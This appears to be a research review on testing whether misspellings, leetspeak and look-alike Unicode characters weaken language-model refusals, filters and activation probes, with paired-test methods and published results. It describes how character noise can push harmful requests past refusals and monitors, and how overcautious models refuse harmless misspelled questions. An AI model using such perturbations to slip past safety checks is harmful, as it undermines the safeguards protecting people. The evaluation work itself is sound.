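# Misspellings, typos and noisy text in tests of language-model safety

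## How misspelled text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers. They also run separate programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and can block either. People write to these systems much as they write to each other. They type fast, spell from memory, put letters in the wrong order, and sometimes change spellings on purpose.

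A request with two letters swapped usually means the same to a human reader as the correctly spelled version, so a system that refuses one should refuse the other. A misspelling can instead cause the system to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Researchers call such changes noise, which here means any change to the characters of a message that still lets a human reader recover its meaning.

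### Kinds of noise

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a survey of the field, found that researchers have no agreed definition of a misspelling. They use "noise", "typo" and "spelling mistake" with overlapping meanings. Linguists make a useful distinction between errors, which come from a gap in the writer's knowledge, and mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness.

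A typing slip is a careless error by someone who knows the correct spelling, such as "ncie" for "nice". A spelling error comes from not knowing the standard spelling or not being able to recall it, as when someone writes "definately" for "definitely". Slips tend to follow the layout of the keyboard, and spelling errors tend to follow the sound of the word, but the cause of a particular misspelling is often unclear. For example, "recieve" could be either. Both kinds of error can produce another correct word, such as "weak" for "week", which a spell checker that only looks words up in a dictionary will miss.

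Some misspellings are deliberate. Stretching "wow" to a dozen letters adds emphasis, and Sperduti and Moreo note that other respellings mark a dialect or a group identity, or get a word past a moderation tool. Leetspeak, a type of deliberate misspelling, replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, as in "cl0sed" for "closed".

Look-alike characters are harder to spot. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has one number for the Latin letter "a" and another for the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. The word "tea" typed with the Cyrillic letter looks normal on most screens, but a computer comparing it with the ordinary word finds no match. Such characters can also get into text by accident, when someone uses a second keyboard layout or copies text from another document.

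### How often real messages contain noise

The most widely repeated figure, "over 40%", comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 look for noise in 500 user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. More than 40% contained typographical errors, grammatical mistakes or content unrelated to the user's main question. The paper's text gives no separate share for typographical errors, so 40% is only a rough upper limit on the share of messages in that sample that contain a misspelling. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeats the figure as the share of inputs with "typographical errors or grammatical noise", which leaves out the unrelated content.

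A second count, by Eltigani, Faisal and colleagues (2025) in *WaLLM*, is much lower. They ran a chatbot on WhatsApp and hand-coded a sample of about 360 typed messages, 9% of which contained spelling errors. Sampling error alone would put the true rate for that service at about 6% to 12%, and the real uncertainty is wider because 6% of the users sent 80% of the messages. The group studied had 96 users, recruited from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States.

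Differences in message length could produce a gap like the one between 9% and 40%, even if both teams had counted the same things, because longer messages are more likely to contain at least one misspelling. If a writer misspells one word in a hundred, a ten-word message has about a 10% chance of containing a misspelling and a fifty-word message about a 40% chance. A prevalence figure is therefore little help in choosing how many errors per word to put in a test unless the message length is also known. Neither team counted deliberate respellings or studied harmful requests, and an average hides the people who misspell far more than others, including many dyslexic and non-native writers.

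### From characters to tokens

Before text reaches most language models, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. The usual way to build the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in training text. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

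*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, describes what happens before those merges apply. Some tokenizers first standardise the Unicode characters, but ten of the fourteen leave them unchanged. Without this step, an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as "e" plus an accent mark can become different tokens. Even the most thorough standard conversion, which turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2, does not turn a Cyrillic letter into its Latin lookalike. Many tokenizers next cut the text at spaces and wherever letters meet digits or punctuation. No token can cross such a cut, so these tokenizers split leetspeak words wherever a digit or symbol replaces a letter.

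The table shows real tokenizer output for "development", as reported in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), and for "doctor", from OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. The splits of "medicine" are illustrative, though the last one follows from the rule about letters and digits.

| Text | Pieces | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| development | development | *From Tokens to Words* |
| develpoment | de, vel, p, oment | *From Tokens to Words* |
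| doctor | doctor | *TokSuite* |
| doctro | doct, ro | *TokSuite* |
| medicine | medicine | illustrative |
| medicnie | med, ic, nie | illustrative |
| m3d1c1n3 | m, 3, d, 1, c, 1, n, 3 | illustrative, by the letter–digit rule |

A person can easily see that "medicnie" is "medicine" with two letters swapped. The model receives three numbers, one for each fragment of the misspelling, instead of the single number for "medicine", and the numbers themselves don't show that the two words are similar. Some typos split into fragments that suggest other words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "youneg", a typo for "young", which splits into "you" and "neg".

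Models still learn to connect a word with its misspellings and other variants, because their training text is full of them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that any language model has to learn to tie all the resulting token sequences to the same word. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) estimates that the words it studied have an average of 213 tokenizations each. Capital letters and surrounding context account for about 13 of those, and misspellings and variants probably account for most of the rest, though the count may include some different words with similar spellings, such as "projection" for "protection".

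The learning is imperfect. Across a range of language tasks, *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when no word in the input is split. *TokSuite* gave simple questions to fourteen models, each with a different tokenizer, and measured how much of its clean-text accuracy each model lost when the questions were misspelled. With English typographical errors, the model using GPT-4o's tokenizer lost 24%. (This was a research model; GPT-4o itself was not in that comparison.) A model that reads raw bytes, and so has no word-sized tokens to break, still lost 17%, so splitting cannot explain all of the loss. Nor can it explain the effect of the "weak" for "week" error. Both words are single tokens, but the swap still made six of the fourteen models fail a question about the number of days in a week.

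Small research models answering quiz questions are a harsh setting, however. David and colleagues compared clean and misspelled messages on three more recent open models, and a language model acting as judge found the user's intent intact in 94.6% of the pairs. It is safe to assume that a current chatbot usually understands a request with ordinary typing errors, though what it does with the request also depends on factors outside the chatbot.

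### Where a deployed system can refuse

A commercial chatbot can refuse a message at four points: an input filter, the model itself, a monitor on the model's internal state, and an output filter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a stack of this sort, with models trained to be safe, classifiers that monitor the model's activations, and real-time scanning of certain conversations to block unsafe output. Companies combine these parts differently, and misspelled text reaches each part in a different way.

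An input filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's message. The simplest kind, a list of banned words, compares characters, so "cl0sed" does not match "closed". The filters around large chatbots are mostly language models, usually smaller than the one they protect. They process tokens and have learned something about meaning, so they can recognise a misspelled word if their training has prepared them for it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose earlier version had an input classifier adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 and an even smaller output classifier.

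The message then reaches the model, which also reads it as tokens and builds up a representation of its meaning layer by layer. The model learns to refuse requests during training, and it can refuse one whose exact wording it has never encountered. Most published safety scores describe this stage. OpenAI, for example, ran its tests of disallowed content without the system-level safeguards, so those results describe only the model and don't show how the full product would treat a misspelled message.

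A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a harm score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe needs far less computation than a second language model reading every message, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) add in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that a probe can score every token, so it can flag a harmful answer before the model finishes writing it.

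A probe reads a model's internal activations rather than the characters or tokens themselves, which may help with misspelled text. But Kramár and colleagues found that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training examples, and considered language models more robust because of their generality. David and colleagues found that an ordinary typo can disturb the activations a probe reads even when the model still interprets the message correctly.

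An output filter checks the model's answer. If the model replies to a garbled question in standard spelling, the user's misspelling hardly affects the filter, unless the filter also takes the question into account. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the incoming message and then evaluates the answer in light of it. In their final production system, a probe screens every exchange and only suspicious ones go on to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. A misspelling that lowers the first score could keep an exchange from reaching the more careful second stage.

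A triggered safeguard does not always produce a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier for Claude Fable 5 fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, which answers instead. A tester who searches only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would wrongly record that the safeguard did not act.

### Why noise might weaken a refusal

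The main explanation goes back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. A model first learns to continue text from a huge, varied collection that includes misspellings. In safety training, developers then teach it to refuse, using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. Wei and colleagues argued that the model can therefore understand some inputs that are too unlike the safety examples to trigger a refusal. They named this failure mismatched generalization and listed leetspeak among the kinds of text it should affect.

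Gaps in safety training are a plausible but incomplete explanation for why misspellings might weaken refusals. Wei and colleagues tested early 2023 models, and their clearest example was Base64, a computer encoding that turns a sentence into a string no person can read at sight. They inferred that safety training probably contained nothing like it. A swapped letter changes text far less than Base64 does. If developers draw safety examples partly from real conversations, those examples already contain typos, and refusal should carry over well to requests with typos. The explanation would then predict a small effect for ordinary typos and a larger one for leetspeak and look-alike characters, which are presumably less common in real conversations. The effect also depends heavily on whether a developer corrects the spelling in its training examples, which outsiders rarely know.

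Later work has repeated the idea more often than it has tested it on misspellings. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it and adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons safeguards fail remain "insufficiently understood". *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) provides indirect support, reporting that training on deliberately perturbed instructions may make models more robust. It tested general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, but not refusal. If the result also held for refusal, adding misspelled harmful requests to safety training should close the gap.

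Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small filter in front of a large model can fall short of that standard without anyone noticing, if the large model can interpret a respelled word that the filter cannot.

A rival possibility is that a model learned to refuse when certain alarming words appear, with little regard for the rest of the sentence. A misspelling would then work by altering the cue word. The two accounts overlap, since relying on cue words is one way of learning too narrowly from a small set of examples, but they predict different results. If the model relies on cue words, one wrong letter in the alarming word should matter more than several elsewhere. Misspelling the alarming word in a harmless question, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, should also reduce wrong refusals. David and colleagues mention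 an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2026) that altered only the harmful keywords and made probes less accurate. That fits the cue-word account, but distinguishing it from a general effect of noise requires a comparison with the same number of edits to other words.

Randomness could also produce much of the apparent effect of misspelling. A chatbot normally picks each token by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The same request can therefore be refused once and answered the next time. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time regardless of spelling, and the request is sent once clean and once misspelled, there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) that one version will be refused and the other answered. These random flips go toward refusal about as often as toward compliance, whereas misspelling that really weakened refusal would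 produce more flips toward compliance.

Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, any small change to the input may change how the model responds to a borderline request. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between five templates for the same questions changed scores by 5% to 10%. If a correctly spelled rewording reverses as many refusals as a typo does, the misspelling itself did not cause the reversals.

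## Building a noisy test set and scoring the answers

A test of misspelled requests has to separate the effect of the misspelling from reversals that would have happened anyway. The simplest way is to compare each request with a noisy copy of itself:

1. Choose a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. Make a noisy copy of every request.
3. Check that a person can still read each copy and that it still asks for the same thing.
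4. Send both versions to the same model with the same settings, and send the clean version a second time as a control.
5. Label every answer as help, a refusal or a failure to understand.
6. Compare the labels within each pair.

Statisticians call this a paired design. A model refuses some requests almost every time and others almost never. If the clean and noisy sets contained different requests, that variation could hide a small effect of spelling or be mistaken for one. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps with 370 harmful requests and five models, although they paraphrased and translated the requests instead of misspelling them. They prepared every altered version in advance and sent the same text to each model, so differences between models could not come from differences in wording.

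### Choosing the requests

Zhou and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections that many safety studies use, and removed duplicates. A model will probably treat two near-identical requests alike, so counting them separately makes a result look more certain than it is.

What counts as harmful depends partly on the developer's policy. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories ranging from terrorism to legal and medical advice. GPT-4o answered 30% of them, partly because OpenAI's published rules allowed it to discuss several of the topics. Answering a request that the developer allows is not a safety failure, so a tester should leave such requests out or report them separately.

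The mix of topics also affects how often answers flip. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four small open models. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests varied that much. A test set full of borderline requests will therefore produce many more flips than a set of flagrant ones, even if the spelling is the same.

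The harmless requests help show how noise changes a model's refusals. If harmful compliance rises and wrong refusals fall, the model has become more permissive in general. If both rise, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures the two errors together and describes two suitable collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, whose requests are harmless but contain alarming words. Those requests are hard cases, so a test meant to show how often misspelling inconveniences ordinary users also needs plain questions about cooking or spreadsheets.

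Zhou and colleagues ran the 250 harmless XSTest requests through the same procedure. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of them were answered in their original form but refused in at least one of four altered forms. For 5% to 13% of the harmful requests, the response went from safe to unsafe in at least one altered form. The researchers caution that the two sets cover different topics, so the ranges are not strictly comparable. A misspelling test could avoid this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same alarming word and about the same length.

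### Making the noisy copies

Noise strength, p, is the share of characters changed. A message of L characters gets p × L edits, rounded down, so at p = 0.05 a 200-character message gets 10. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, used this definition with p = 0.05. They scaled the edits to the length of the message because a fixed number could garble a short request but barely change a long one. Because of the rounding, a message of fewer than 20 characters gets no edits at this strength. A tester should remove such messages, since including them makes the measured effect of noise look smaller.

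A per-character edit probability p of 0.05 adds a lot of noise. A five-letter word then has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of containing at least one edit. For a writer who misspells one word in a hundred, p is only about 0.002. It makes sense to test several values of p, including low ones, and to report how edits were counted, since swapping two neighbouring letters could count as one edit or two.

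The source of the noise matters as much as its strength. Vega and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted characters at random positions, drawing new ones from the letters, digits and punctuation marks of ordinary English text. "How do I bake bread?" might become "How do I b&ke br7ead?" A short program can produce this noise at an exact strength and repeat it for any set of requests, so it is a good way to test whether a model's refusals depend on the exact characters. But few people type an ampersand in the middle of a word, so tests with random edits cannot measure the refusal rate for ordinary users.

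Neighbouring-key slips imitate hurried typing more closely. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) provides a program, MulTypo, that generates them from each language's keyboard layout. On an English keyboard, "bake" might become "bske". Such a program still leaves out spelling errors such as "definately" and slips that a phone's autocorrect turns into different words.

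Misspellings collected from people are real errors, including both sound-based and real-word errors. But a list of them contains only the words that its contributors happened to misspell, so it may lack the technical or alarming words that matter most in a harmful request. Combining errors from many writers in one message also creates a pattern that no single writer would produce. The tester can't set p in advance and has to measure it afterwards by counting the characters that differ.

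Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write the misspelled versions. The results can look natural, but the amount of noise is hard to control, and the rewriting model may change more than the spelling. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a safety-trained model may refuse to rewrite a harmful request or may distort it. For most purposes, the best choice is probably to test both random edits, which make the amount of noise easy to control, and one human-like kind of noise, which is more realistic. If only the random edits change a model's refusals, the result is weak evidence about the effect of everyday typos.

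Each copy then needs a readability check, because a change that no reader can undo is not noise in the sense used here. The tester can show the noisy copy to someone who has not seen the original and ask them to write out what it says. If they get it wrong, the tester drops both the copy and the original. This has to happen before anyone looks at the model's answers, or it becomes too easy to discard inconvenient results.

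Zhou and colleagues had a language model compare each altered version with its original. The model rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the intent, but only 82% of the versions that rephrased the request as an indirect or hypothetical question. A language model is a weaker check than a person for misspellings, because it may recover text that a person can't, and seeing the original makes the noisy copy easier to read.

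### Separating noise from chance

Sending the clean request twice shows how many flips to expect by chance. If 10% of clean–noisy pairs flip and 6% of clean–clean pairs do, the misspelling accounts for only about 4 of the 10 percentage points.

Published baselines differ widely. Zhou and colleagues sent each clean request five times at temperature 0 to two of the models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 changed its wording in 98% of the repeats, but none of the 370 requests changed safety label on either model. Larsen, also using five runs, found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model, and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

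Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Larsen tested smaller models, used three labels instead of two, and included copyright requests, which were not among Zhou and colleagues' four categories of harm. The output of Larsen's automatic judge was also partly random. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, and for 9 of these requests the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently. Testers therefore need to measure the baseline for their own combination of model, settings and judge.

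The control should also use the same number of answers as the comparison. At the 90% refusal rate in the earlier example, two answers disagree 18% of the time, but five answers include at least one disagreement 41% of the time. Larsen's five-run figures are therefore too high to subtract from a flip rate that compares one clean answer with one noisy answer.

At temperature 0 the clean–clean flip rate can be close to zero, so this control cannot show whether misspelling has a larger effect than any other change to the text. In Zhou and colleagues' test, rewordings with no deliberate misspellings still changed the outcome for some requests on all five models. The tester therefore also needs to send a correctly spelled rewording of each request.

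### Comparing the pairs

Suppose a tester sends a model 400 harmful requests, each in a clean and a noisy version, with these invented results:

| | Noisy version refused | Noisy version answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version refused | 340 | 28 | 368 |
| Clean version answered | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with real help. Here it rises from 8% (32/400) to 12% (48/400). The wrong refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and a full report would include a second table for it.

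The flip rate is the share of requests whose outcome changed in either direction, (28 + 12)/400 = 10%. The net change is the difference between the two directions, (28 − 12)/400 = 4 percentage points. The flip rate can be high even when the net change is zero. If 20 requests had flipped each way, 10% of users would still have received a different outcome because of their spelling or by chance, but the model would have been no more likely overall to help with harm.

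McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It leaves out the 360 requests whose outcome stayed the same. If noise has no overall effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With b flips toward compliance and c toward refusal, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which here is 16²/40 = 6.4. The p-value is about 0.01, so a lean at least this strong would turn up about once in a hundred tests if noise had no overall effect. (This p-value is unrelated to the noise strength p.) The exact version of the test, which calculates the probabilities directly and is safer when there are few flips, gives a p-value of 0.017. A 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about 1 to 7 points.

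A tester who treated the 8% and 12% as coming from two separate groups of 400 would get a p-value of about 0.06 from the same data and might conclude that the noise had no effect. McNemar's test also allows for random flips, which tend to cancel out, but the clean–clean control is still needed to interpret the 10% flip rate.

The power of the test depends on the number of flips, not the number of requests. If all the flips go in the same direction, the exact test needs at least six to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhou and colleagues ran 20 such comparisons, with a median of 26 flips each. With 26 flips, at least 19 must go the same way to reach that threshold. The researchers calculated that they had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the flips split about 78 to 22 or more unevenly.

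If a model flips on 2% of requests, a test needs 1,300 requests to produce 26 flips. Finding no significant difference over a few hundred requests to a model that refuses nearly everything is therefore weak evidence that misspelling has no effect. Running many tests creates the opposite risk, because each extra model or type of noise adds another chance of a false alarm. At the 0.05 level, 20 tests produce one false alarm on average when there is no real effect. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, and 6 of their 20 comparisons remained significant. In most of those, the altered version lowered compliance.

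### Scoring the answers

All of these figures depend on labelling the answers correctly. Xie and colleagues and Vega and colleagues both judged each answer against the original request, even when the model had received an altered one. If a model misreads a garbled harmful request and answers a harmless question instead, it has neither refused nor helped with the harm. The labeller should decide whether the answer gives real help with the original request.

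SORRY-Bench has only two labels and counts a nonsensical answer as a refusal. That is reasonable for measuring harmful help, but it can make a model that misunderstood a request look as if it had declined on safety grounds. When Xie and colleagues sent requests in codes such as Morse, most models could not understand them, and harmful compliance dropped by 15 to 68 points. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test for models that take sound and images, records separately whether the model understood the request, whether its answer was harmful and whether it refused. Five language models vote on each label, and the majority vote matched the human verdict about 92% of the time on a sample of 500.

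Separate labels like these suit misspelled text well. A reply such as "Did you mean…?" belongs under "did not understand", not under refusals. The tester should still include these replies in the total when calculating rates, because otherwise the clean and noisy rates would cover different sets of requests.

People can label a few hundred answers, but larger studies use an automatic judge, usually another language model. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels and used most of them to check a range of judges. They measured each judge's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. About 70% of the answers were refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would agree with people about 70% of the time and still have a kappa of zero. The table gives their results,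 in percent, for three judges from 2024.

| Judge | Kappa | Refusals labelled correctly | Harmful help labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 78.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 81.0 | 91.1 | 93.4 |
| Keyword matching | 37.3 | 74.5 | 65.9 |

Keyword matching looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It misses refusals worded differently and mistakes an answer with a disclaimer for a refusal. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar method, which labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe, while their main judge labelled 4% to 20% unsafe. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged answers as well as the much larger GPT-4o after training on 2,640 of the human labels. But those labels covered answers to the same 440 requests, so its performance may not carry over to a different set.

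A judge with a lower kappa can measure a low compliance rate more accurately than the judge with the highest kappa. Suppose a model complies with 8% of clean requests and 12% of noisy ones, and the judges make errors at the rates in the table. The measured rates would be 9.6% and 12.6% with the GPT-4o judge, and 15.7% and 19.0% with the fine-tuned Mistral judge. The Mistral judge's rates are so high because it mislabels 9% of refusals as help, and most of the responses are refusals. Both judges would understate the 4-point difference, which would measure about 3.0 points with GPT-4o and 3.4 with Mistral.

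Newer judges can agree closely with people. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on 185 answers. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed less closely with Claude (0.67). Simple labels seem to be more reproducible than graded ones. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two open models labelled the same 140 answers and reached a kappa of 0.90 on whether the tested model had complied, but they gave the same refusal score only 41% of the time.

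However, judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models, and the judges matched the labels only slightly better than chance. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so taking a vote among them did not solve the problem.

That result makes automatic judging look less reliable than it would be across a whole test, because another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that most judges get right. The result is still a serious warning for a paired test, where a pair counts as a flip toward compliance only if the judge flags the noisy answer and not the clean one. A small number of doubtful answers can decide the outcome of such a test.

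A judge's accuracy also varies with the subject and style of the answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers in the style of a story. People found the rewritten answers as harmful as the originals, but one widely used judge missed 36% of the harmful answers instead of 12%, in a sample with only 50 harmful answers. If a misspelled question draws a chattier reply than the clean version, the judge's error rate could differ between the two replies.

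The most useful safeguard is to have people read both answers in every flipped pair, without knowing which request was noisy. In the 400-request example, they would read 80 of the 800 answers. They should also read a sample of the unflipped pairs to find flips that the judge missed.

### How these tests go wrong

Noise that destroys meaning makes a model look safer than it is. The model can't help with a request it doesn't understand, so harmful compliance falls. If the tester has no separate label for misunderstandings, wrong refusals on the harmless set also appear to rise. Testing at several noise strengths helps expose the problem. If compliance rises at low strengths and then falls as misunderstandings become common, the fall probably comes from lost meaning rather than better safety.

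A judge whose error rates differ between the noisy and clean halves of the test set can bias the result in either direction. If it mislabels refusals as help 4 percentage points more often in the noisy half, and the true compliance rate is 8% in both halves, compliance would appear to rise by 3.7 points, nearly the whole effect in the example. If the judge instead misses more of the harmful help in the noisy half, it could hide a real increase.

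Counting a request as answered if any of many noisy copies succeeds overstates compliance, because each copy gives the judge another chance to report a false success. It also makes the comparison unfair to a clean request that the model received only once. In Vega and colleagues' human check, the judge wrongly reported success for about 2% of harmless results with clean requests, and for 16% to 20% when the model had 25 tries with random character edits and any one success counted. The number of tries can account for this rise even if the judge reads noisy text as well as clean text, since independent errors at the clean rate would produce at least one false success in 25 tries about 45% of the time.

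A test set without harmless requests favours overcautious models. A model that refused every misspelled message would get a perfect safety score but be useless to anyone who types badly. Vega and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a version of the open model Zephyr that developers had trained to resist attacks using appended gibberish. The model refused more harmless questions when a random string followed them.

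Testing with a single noise seed, the number that determines which characters a program changes, can make the result too high or too low. That seed may happen to damage the alarming words in many requests or in almost none. The confidence interval won't show this error because it doesn't account for variation between seeds. Making several noisy copies of each request with different seeds and averaging their outcomes reduces the error. The tester should still count each request, not each copy, as one independent case.

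Testing only requests that the model initially refused overstates how much a change to the text weakens refusals. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 such requests for each of two GPT-4-series models and rephrased each one 25 times. The models answered only 4% to 5% of the rephrasings, but they answered at least one rephrasing of 28% to 32% of the requests. Because the test included no requests that the models had originally answered, it could not detect any change toward refusal. In the 400-request example, the same design would find 28 new answers among 368 refusals, or 7.6%, and miss the 12 requests that changed from answered to refused. Even a change with no effect would appear to weaken refusals, because the model would answer some requests by chance on the second attempt.

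Cutting answers short usually understates harmful compliance. Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens and note that a long answer may be cut off before its harmful part. This could happen more often with noisy requests if the model begins its answer by working out what the user meant to write.

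## Testing ordinary typing and spelling errors

Several research teams have added everyday-looking errors to harmful requests and submitted each altered request to the model once. The errors led models to comply with some requests they had refused when spelled correctly, and to refuse some they had complied with. Most models showed little or no net increase in harmful compliance, but two small models from 2024 complied clearly more often.

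### Misspelled requests in SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 add misspellings to all 440 SORRY-Bench requests, then tested eight models on the misspelled versions. GPT-4 also rewrote the requests in other styles, such as with technical terms or as questions instead of commands. The table gives each model's harmful compliance rate on the original requests and the change in percentage points for three of the styles.

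| Model | Original requests | Misspelled | Technical terms | Phrased as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +19 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 0 | +15 | −1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +8 | +10 | +2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | +1 | +10 | −1 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | +12 | +17 | −1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | −2 | +13 | −8 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | +2 | +16 | −13 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | +1 | +8 | −11 |

Misspelling raised harmful compliance by about 3 points on average, and nearly all of the increase came from Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. Using a subject's technical terms raised it by more than 13 points on average and had a larger effect than misspelling on every model.

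The models mostly answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some requests would have flipped by chance. The published rates don't show how many did, but the size of the net change limits how much chance could explain. Gemma's 12-point change is about 53 requests, and Llama-3-8B's 8-point change is about 35. Both would be significant at the 0.05 level in McNemar's test however many requests had flipped. GPT-4o's 5-point change, about 22 requests, would be significant unless more than about 126 of the 440 requests had flipped, which seems unlikely. The other five changes are at most about nine requests each and could easily be chance.

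GPT-4 also wrote the versions in the question column, but without deliberate misspellings, so they help to check whether the larger changes came from its rewriting rather than from the misspelling. Phrasing the request as a question changed Gemma's compliance by 1 point and Llama-3-8B's by 2. These models therefore don't seem to become more permissive whenever GPT-4 rewrites a request, which makes misspelling a more likely cause of their increases. The question form made Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat refuse more, and its effect on them was much larger than that of misspelling.

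Errors by the automatic judge could matter more for GPT-4o than for Gemma. If the judge mistook refusals for help 5 percentage points more often when requests were misspelled, that would account for about 3.5 points of GPT-4o's 5-point increase, but only about a third of Gemma's.

The results don't show a simple relationship with model size. Llama-3-70B barely changed while the smaller Llama-3 model became more compliant, as one would expect if larger models handle misspelled text better. But GPT-4o changed more than the older and weaker GPT-3.5, and three of the small models hardly changed. Mistral and OpenChat already answered about two-thirds of the clean requests, so they had fewer refusals that misspellings could turn into answers.

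It is also unclear how closely the misspelled copies match what ordinary users type, because Xie and colleagues took the misspelling style from a list of attack styles that Samvelyan and colleagues had used to look for weaknesses in models.

### Newer models on the same requests

All eight of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, a study of how to make refusals more supportive, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) used the same collection, including the misspelled copies, to test the newer open model Qwen3.5-27B. They removed 37 requests that overlapped with their own training data. The model answered 17.1% of the remaining 403 clean requests, 21.8% of the slang versions and 16.1% of the role-play versions.

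Average compliance across all 19 rewritten versions was 25.4%. Excluding the results published for individual styles leaves an average of roughly 20% to 25% for misspelling, uncommon dialects and technical terms, assuming that the result for translation into Marathi lies between those for French and Malayalam. These three styles therefore raised compliance by an average of about 3 to 8 points. If technical terms had the largest effect, as they did on average in the 2024 results, the rise from misspelling alone was probably below that average.

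Barmina and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 harmful requests paired with supportive refusals. The fine-tuned version answered none of the 403 misspelled requests under any of three system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It answered essentially none of the clean ones either. Misspelling therefore does not always weaken refusal, at least on requests similar to those in the training data. But the training did not make the model safer in general. The fine-tuned model refused only 17% of the 200 harmful requests in XSTest, while the original model refused 59%.

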